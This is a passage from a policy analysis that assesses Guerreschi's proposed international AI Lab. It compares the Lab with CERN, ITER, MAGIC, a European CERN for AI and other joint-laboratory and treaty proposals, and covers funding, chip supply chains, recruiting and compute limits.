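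The logic is sound if nearly all the companies join. Until then, a member has given part of its technology to a consortium but still faces the rivals that stayed out. Guerreschi's only answer to the problem of who joins first is to offer privileges to early joiners.

A leading company's best reason to refuse to join the Lab is that it could not undo the decision. Abecassis and colleagues point out that frontier AI depends more on trade secrets than on patents. A company can end a patent licence, but it cannot take back what its partners have learned about how it trains its models. Those secrets are now worth a great deal. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts OpenAI's revenue at over $40 billion a year and reports $65 billion for Anthropic, both extrapolated from recent sales. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as a bet on AI that improves itself, with the company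 expecting to lose to its rivals if the bet fails. If a company with that view joined, it would be sharing its methods when it thinks they matter most.

The Lab's money would not change the calculation. Nolan reports that Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September 2026, nearly ten times the Lab's opening fund. In *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, Hutcheson (2026) concludes from Anthropic's case that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier computing.

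The terms would appeal more to companies that are behind, because they would give up little and gain permanent access to whatever the other partners brought. The Lab could therefore attract mostly partners that would gain more from its technology than they could add to it, and it would then have to reach the frontier at its own expense.

Guerreschi also misjudges companies' legal duties. The Association states that US law requires companies to put shareholder value first, and it designed the terms to raise their market valuations. But Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people the company affects. They have more legal freedom to join the Lab than the Association assumed, so the main obstacle is commercial.

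### Chips and mutual dependency

The Lab would need large numbers of advanced AI chips, most of which American companies design. The Association expected these chips to be scarce and subject to export controls. It proposed joint diplomacy, partnerships with states that host important chip firms, and possibly developing the Lab's own chips. The last option would be slow and expensive. Abecassis and colleagues cite a cost of more than $500 billion over 20 years for bringing chip production back to the United States.

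The larger idea is "mutual dependency", which Guerreschi took from a former head of the Dutch company ASML. The Lab's members would not try to make everything themselves. They would control enough of the supply chain that the superpowers needed them as much as they needed the superpowers. *Building a democratic global governance of AI through a public-private consortium*, which Guerreschi wrote in early 2024, names the states that matter most:

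- The Netherlands is home to ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits on chips.
- Germany has Zeiss and Trumpf, which supply the optics and lasers for those machines.
- Taiwan manufactures nearly all of the most advanced AI chips.
- South Korea is catching up in chip manufacturing, in Guerreschi's account.

Guerreschi understates the importance of South Korea, whose companies make most of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI estimates that this memory now accounts for 63% of the cost of an AI chip's components, up from 52% in early 2024.

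Together these states could do real damage by withholding supplies. Existing data centres would keep running, but their share of the world's AI computing power would soon shrink. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5 times a year. At a constant rate, chips sold in the past year make up 1 − 1/2.5, or 60%, of all the AI computing power ever sold. A superpower that lost its supply for a year would therefore fall far behind one that did not.

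But Guerreschi concedes that ASML, Zeiss and Trumpf in turn rely on American firms. ASML makes the light sources for its best machines in California. The United States also claims authority over some foreign products that rely on American technology, and Taiwan and South Korea depend on the United States for their defence. If the Lab's members cut off American companies, Washington could stop the Lab's supply of chips and halt much of ASML's production.

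These states have so far tended to side with Washington. In 2019, under American pressure, the Dutch government did not renew ASML's licence to ship one of its most advanced machines to China, and in 2023 it extended controls to some less advanced ones. If the four states stay out of the Lab, or join it and keep following American export policy, the other members have almost nothing to bargain with. The African and South American states that Guerreschi says he consulted could offer money and energy, but no hard-to-replace part of the chip supply chain.

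American policy on chip exports also changes quickly. In May 2025 the United States withdrew a rule that would have limited sales to most countries. That December President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to China in return for 25% of the revenue. The Lab would have to plan data centres years ahead, even though the United States can change the export rules within months. Smugglers also get around the controls. Stewart reports trade data suggesting that they moved about $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia.

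The Lab's members would also have more leverage over China than over the United States because, according to Stewart, China is more exposed to disruptions in the chip supply chain. That leverage would weaken with each use, since a state that loses access to foreign chips starts to build its own, as China did in response to American controls. Guerreschi compares mutual dependency to the nuclear balance of terror, but nuclear deterrence does not weaken in the same way.

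### Attracting researchers

The Association would pay staff the global market rate and rely on the Lab's public mission to attract them. Researchers have changed employers for such reasons before, as when OpenAI drew people from DeepMind and when a group left OpenAI to found Anthropic. The Association hopes the Lab could be the next "most ethical" project, and that fear of authoritarian politics in the superpowers would bring in more recruits.

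The Lab would have a large pool of researchers to recruit from. Abecassis and colleagues found that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine learning researchers came from, or were working in, countries other than the United States and China. The count is generous because it includes people who left their home countries long ago and built careers in California. Senior academics are also cited more than the engineers who run large training projects. Still, the finding shows that the leading American companies rely heavily on people with ties to other countries.

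The Lab would find it difficult to match AI companies' pay. In June 2025 Sam Altman said Meta had offered OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Much of what AI companies pay is stock that may rise steeply in value, and the Association does not say whether the Lab's staff would receive shares. The Public AI Network's *Airbus for AI* (2025) lists the gap in pay among the main reasons countries such as Canada, Germany and Japan have struggled to produce competitive AI.

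The security rules might also deter recruits. The Association wants stricter vetting and oversight of staff than at the most sensitive nuclear and biological laboratories. Member states would have to pass laws to stop staff from leaking what they learn. Such rules make sense for dangerous technology, but they could make it hard to publish research or to take a later job at an AI company. They also fit badly with the Association's own examples, since it credits OpenAI's and Meta's early recruiting success to their commitment to openness.

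## How the Lab compares with a "CERN for AI" and other joint projects

CERN's founding treaty requires it to publish its results, so it avoids the conflict between openness and secrecy that the Lab would face. "CERN for AI" has become a popular name for plans for several states to jointly fund a large AI research centre. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, lists details the name doesn't specify in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, including the centre's goals, its member countries, what companies would get for joining and whether it would be a government agency. Guerreschi cites CERN as a precedent too, but the Lab would be very different from it.

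### CERN and ITER

CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) came into force in September 1954. It restricts CERN to research of "a pure scientific and fundamental character", mainly on high-energy particles, and keeps it out of military work. CERN may run accelerators, train researchers and advise other institutions. The list of permitted activities does not include selling products or regulating other people's research.

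Each member state has one vote in CERN's Council and pays according to its national income. Ordinary decisions need a simple majority, programme budgets need two-thirds, and admitting a new state needs every member's agreement. Late joiners must also pay towards what earlier members spent on buildings and equipment, so a state saves little by waiting. This rule addresses the problem of who joins first more simply than the temporary privileges Guerreschi offers, and it gives the founders no extra votes.

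The Trustless Computing Association wrongly describes CERN as a venture "to advance nuclear energy capabilities". The "nuclear" in CERN's name refers to the physics of the atomic nucleus. The mistake suggests that states use CERN to jointly develop a valuable technology, when they use it to share the cost of scientific instruments that none of them could easily afford alone. CERN is also much smaller than the proposed Lab. The Association puts CERN's budget at $1.2 billion a year, so the Lab's initial $15 billion would fund CERN for more than twelve years.

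ITER, the fusion reactor under construction in France, is a closer precedent. It aims at a technology with commercial value, and its members include both the United States and China. But it is badly late. It was once due to produce its first plasma (the hot gas in which fusion takes place) in 2016, according to Physics World's *ITER fusion reactor hit by massive decade-long delay and €5bn price hike*. In *The ITER Project*, the project's director-general, Barabaschi (2024), replaced the plan for a brief test in 2025 with one for a more complete machine that would start research in 2034. Operation with the deuterium-tritium fuel needed for large-scale fusion would follow in 2039, according to *ITER's new project baseline*, an article from the Polish plasma research institute IFPiLM.

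The Trustless Computing Association gives ITER's cost as $20 billion. TechSpot reports more than $22 billion, and the 2024 schedule would add another €5 billion. Nobody can state an exact total because members contribute components as well as cash. The Lab's total cost would be even harder to calculate, since its company partners would contribute staff and trade secrets, which are harder to price than components.

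In June 2026, ITER's Council welcomed "significant progress" under the new schedule (ITER, 2026). But the EU's auditors see increased legal, technical and financial risks, according to Science|Business' *Changes in the scope and milestones for ITER*.

Some of ITER's delay comes from the difficulty of fusion, a problem the Lab would not have. But the Lab could tolerate far less delay. If training costs keep growing 3.5 times a year, as Epoch AI estimates, the leading training run would cost about twelve times as much after a two-year delay.

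### Four other designs

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, propose one highly secure facility as the only place in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Everyone else would have to keep training runs below 10²⁴ computing operations. MAGIC would first try to build AI that it could prove safe and that matched existing systems, and would stop if it failed. *Taking control* (2023), a policy paper, adopts the idea and proposes letting innovation proceed once "world leaders and AI experts" had judged it safe and beneficial.

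The most detailed plan comes from the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a European laboratory would need €30 billion to €35 billion over its first three years, including about €25 billion for data centres. Outside research groups would do much of the work, and in-house teams would handle the sensitive parts.

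In a blueprint published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Abecassis and colleagues argue that without a joint programme, mid-sized AI powers must either depend on American or Chinese AI or use less AI and fall behind.

Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, published by the legal site Lawfare, propose that the two countries merge a leading company from each, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek.

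| Project | Members | Who pays | Who votes | Product | Ban on others' dangerous AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Lab | Any state or AI company, starting with about seven states | Mainly investors and lenders, backed by advance purchases | Member states, under rules not yet written | Frontier AI, licensed and sold | Yes, through a sister agency |
| CERN | European states at first, others by unanimous consent | Member states, by national income | One vote per state | Published physics research | No |
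| MAGIC | All countries, perhaps led by the US and China | Member states, with no formula given | Not specified | Scientific results first, general-purpose AI later | Yes, above a computing limit |
| European CERN for AI | EU and EEA states, the UK, Switzerland and Canada | The EU, member states and companies | One representative per state, with votes partly weighted by investment | General-purpose AI, licensed to companies | No |
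| Oxford Martin blueprint | Mid-sized AI powers | Members, in money and in kind | Not specified | Frontier models, probably licensed | No |
| US-China lab | The US and China | Both governments | Not specified | One base model in two national versions | No |

### What sets the Lab apart

Only the Lab would combine a commercial business with a worldwide regulator. The business would give states a reason to accept the regulator, and it could replace much of the annual public funding that an organization like CERN needs. But the Lab would have a conflict of interest, because it would sell AI while regulating its competitors.

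MAGIC also comes with a ban, but it would have no rivals in advanced AI to treat unfairly. As a monopolist, it would instead be tempted to define "advanced" so broadly that it kept out harmless competition. The other three proposals avoid both problems by leaving regulation to someone else, so they do nothing directly to stop dangerous AI elsewhere.

The closest commercial parallel to the Lab is *Airbus for AI*, the Public AI Network's plan for a company that would unite the AI efforts of countries such as Canada, France and Japan. Governments helped Airbus by promising to buy its aircraft, and the plan suggests similar promises for AI, which would resemble Guerreschi's advance contracts. Each country would adapt the shared models to its own languages and run them in its own data centres.

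However, *Airbus for AI* proposes starting with ten people, who would spend three months building a first product from existing open models, with about $150,000 of computing. This would test cheaply whether the partners could work together and whether anyone wanted the product. The Lab would have to raise $15 billion before it had answered either question. *Airbus for AI* also calls for a planned shutdown if the company fails to deliver, which Guerreschi's plan lacks.

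Opening the Lab to all states would widen the ban and make it harder to dismiss the project as a club for rich countries. But each new member would add people who might copy the Lab's models, and some governments would want those models for war or surveillance. Petropoulos and colleagues address these risks with tiers of membership. Full members would vote and have access to the most sensitive models, while partial members would get cloud services and less sensitive research.

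Hausenloy and colleagues propose a similar split, in which many states would join the ban but few would take part in the most advanced research. Guerreschi instead promises every state an equal footing. His proposed controlled inspections would limit who sees the most dangerous components, but he would probably have to limit membership rights as well.

A few small states could start without the superpowers or anyone's permission and write the first draft of the rules, but they would have very little computing power at first. According to Abecassis and colleagues, the United States controls about 75% of the world's AI computing power and China 15%, so a group without either could use a tenth of it at most. That could be enough for the partnership in the Oxford Martin blueprint, which would still give its members secure access to AI and more weight in negotiations if it came third. The Lab,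 however, is supposed to lead or share the lead, and its ban has to work in the United States and China, which develop most frontier AI.

Goldstein and Salib start with the two superpowers because neither could trust the other to share its best model, a problem that Guerreschi's plan does not address. Copying a finished model costs almost nothing, so neither country would gain a decisive advantage if both always shared their best one. But either might keep a better model secret. If both governments put their money and best researchers into one laboratory, and it stayed ahead of all others, each would know that it had the best AI available.

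This only shifts the problem of trust, because each side would still need to know that the other had no better laboratory in hiding, and Goldstein and Salib propose no inspections. They also want the two countries to have roughly equal computing power for running models. If that rule covered all AI computing, the United States would have to give up about two-fifths of its share. Their plan includes the right countries from the beginning, but it would require a very large concession from the stronger one.

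### What governments have started

The European Union has taken some steps towards a shared AI programme. In July 2024, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen promised a European AI Research Council that would pool resources much as CERN does, according to The Next Web's *CERN for AI may be the EU's ‘last chance’* (2024). The Commission later announced the Resource for AI Science in Europe (RAISE), which is meant to lead to this council. In its response to a Commission consultation, the Centre for Future Generations argued that a well-designed RAISE could become the research hub of a CERN for AI.

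Europe is also buying hardware. Abecassis and colleagues list the German supercomputer Jupiter, with 24,000 AI chips, and five planned "gigafactories" that would each have more than 100,000 chips by 2027. These would be a strong base for a joint laboratory. But Petropoulos and colleagues point out that the EU's existing AI Factories, which give start-ups and academics access to supercomputers, have neither a focused research strategy nor a governance structure suited to very capable AI.

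EU countries have also funded joint teams, such as OpenEuroLLM, to build language models. *Airbus for AI* describes the results of public model-building so far as a scattered set of models "that are not actually being used". Guerreschi's proposed Lab would need things these programmes lack, including customers, company partners and members outside Europe.

### Objections to joint laboratories

Ho and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, gave an early account of the general idea, which they called the Frontier AI Collaborative. Governments and companies would jointly develop or buy advanced AI and distribute it to the members. Their models for it include Gavi, an alliance that buys vaccines in bulk for poorer countries, and the same 1946 plan for an Atomic Development Authority that inspired Guerreschi. Little of the debate has addressed Guerreschi's plan. Hausenloy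 and colleagues, Goldstein and Salib, and *Airbus for AI* do not mention it, but the objections to the kind of laboratory they discuss also apply to his.

A new, well-funded laboratory might speed up the race it is supposed to calm, because it would compete for chips and researchers, and the leading companies might respond by moving faster. Ho and colleagues reply that a strong neutral coalition could make a race less dangerous, because states would have less to fear from falling behind if they could still get advanced AI from the coalition.

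That reply works only if the laboratory stays near the frontier and states trust it to keep supplying them. Guerreschi could add that the Lab would reduce the number of competitors if companies moved their main work into it, and that it would be open to merging with projects run by the superpowers. But companies would be free to keep developing their own models, so the Lab would probably be one more competitor at first.

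Another concern is that a single centre would concentrate power and attract thieves. Hausenloy and colleagues want MAGIC to be in a neutral country such as Singapore and cut off from the internet, with background checks and divided teams. They cite the Manhattan Project, the wartime American programme to build an atomic bomb, as evidence that large projects can be kept secret. It employed about 130,000 people at its peak. This is a poor example because Klaus Fuchs and other spies passed the bomb's design to the Soviet Union, which tested a close copy in 1949.

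Hausenloy and colleagues also consider a network of fewer than ten laboratories, each with its own scientific direction. This would spread power and allow more approaches to safety, but it would give thieves more targets.

Defenders of joint laboratories can argue that the alternatives would concentrate power more. Scher and colleagues estimate that between one and ten people might control the first superintelligence if a private company built it. Abecassis and colleagues add that a group of states with different interests would find it harder than a single state to deny others access to its AI. Shared ownership is better than control by a handful of executives, provided that the members can overrule the laboratory's managers, but Guerreschi has not yet written the rules that would let them do so.

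States also move more slowly than companies, as ITER shows. Petropoulos and colleagues want to avoid a new treaty for this reason. They would set up their laboratory as a Joint Undertaking, an existing type of EU body for research with private partners. EuroHPC, the EU's supercomputing programme, began operating as a Joint Undertaking ten months after it was proposed. But it hired slowly, and in 2023 it still had only 36 staff. The Lab could not take this form because Guerreschi wants a new worldwide organization, designed by a constituent assembly.

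The last common objection is that basic physics is a poor model for a technology with military and commercial value. CERN's members lose little by publishing, because discoveries like the Higgs boson can't be sold or used as weapons. CERN's convention also lets a state withhold information when sharing it would harm national security. This exception rarely matters at CERN, but it could cover most of the important work at an AI laboratory.

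*Airbus for AI* makes the commercial side of this argument, saying that CERN-style consortia have the "wrong incentives for product" and too little access to capital. Petropoulos and colleagues largely agree. They keep CERN's pooled funding but take their research structure from ARPA, the American defence research agency, which gives its programme directors wide freedom to choose and stop projects. The objection therefore applies mainly to the name "CERN for AI". It also applies less to Guerreschi's proposal, because he planned from the start to sell the Lab's products.

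### A treaty without a laboratory

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues doesn't include a laboratory. The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations and approves and monitors those above 10²². Any group of more than 16 top-end AI chips, worth about $500,000, would have to be in a monitored facility. The coalition would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer.

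They mention joint development as an alternative but reject it because, in their view, nobody yet knows how to make a superintelligence share human values, and joint ownership would not change that. Their plan includes a "globally-monitored AI development project" only as one possible condition for ending the halt, together with reliable safety methods.

A laboratory could still help a treaty by giving states without an AI industry something in return for joining. Scher and colleagues propose offering such states security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and imposing sanctions if necessary. These measures might be enough when both superpowers are pressing states to sign, but Guerreschi's founding states would need the Lab's profits and technology to attract others.

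The second benefit is defence. Ho and colleagues suggest that a joint laboratory could give experts a head start in studying dangerous AI, repair weaknesses in critical infrastructure and help check that states obey the rules. They also note that an AI good enough for this work would be unusually dangerous if someone stole it.

Against these benefits stands a risk to the ban itself. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of AI ability by a factor of three each year. If a dangerous model needs 10²⁴ operations today, then after *n* years:

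*operations needed = 10²⁴ ÷ 3ⁿ*

After a little more than four years, the same model would need fewer than 10²² operations, and its makers could train it without approval or monitoring. The research ban is meant to stop the number of operations needed from falling. A frontier laboratory would keep finding better methods, which are much easier to smuggle out than a data centre.

Hausenloy and colleagues recognise the danger and would vet MAGIC's research before sharing it, even with member states. Such vetting would be much harder for the Lab, because it would owe its company partners permanent access to its technology.

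If a treaty already includes both superpowers, a laboratory competing at the frontier would therefore add more risk than it removed. The AI Safety Project, which Ho and colleagues describe separately from their Collaborative, would be a safer choice. Modelled on CERN and ITER, it would study how to make AI reliable and would get access to advanced models through agreements with the companies that make them. Ho and colleagues warn that companies might refuse to give it enough access, and that it could draw safety researchers away from the labs building the most capable AI.
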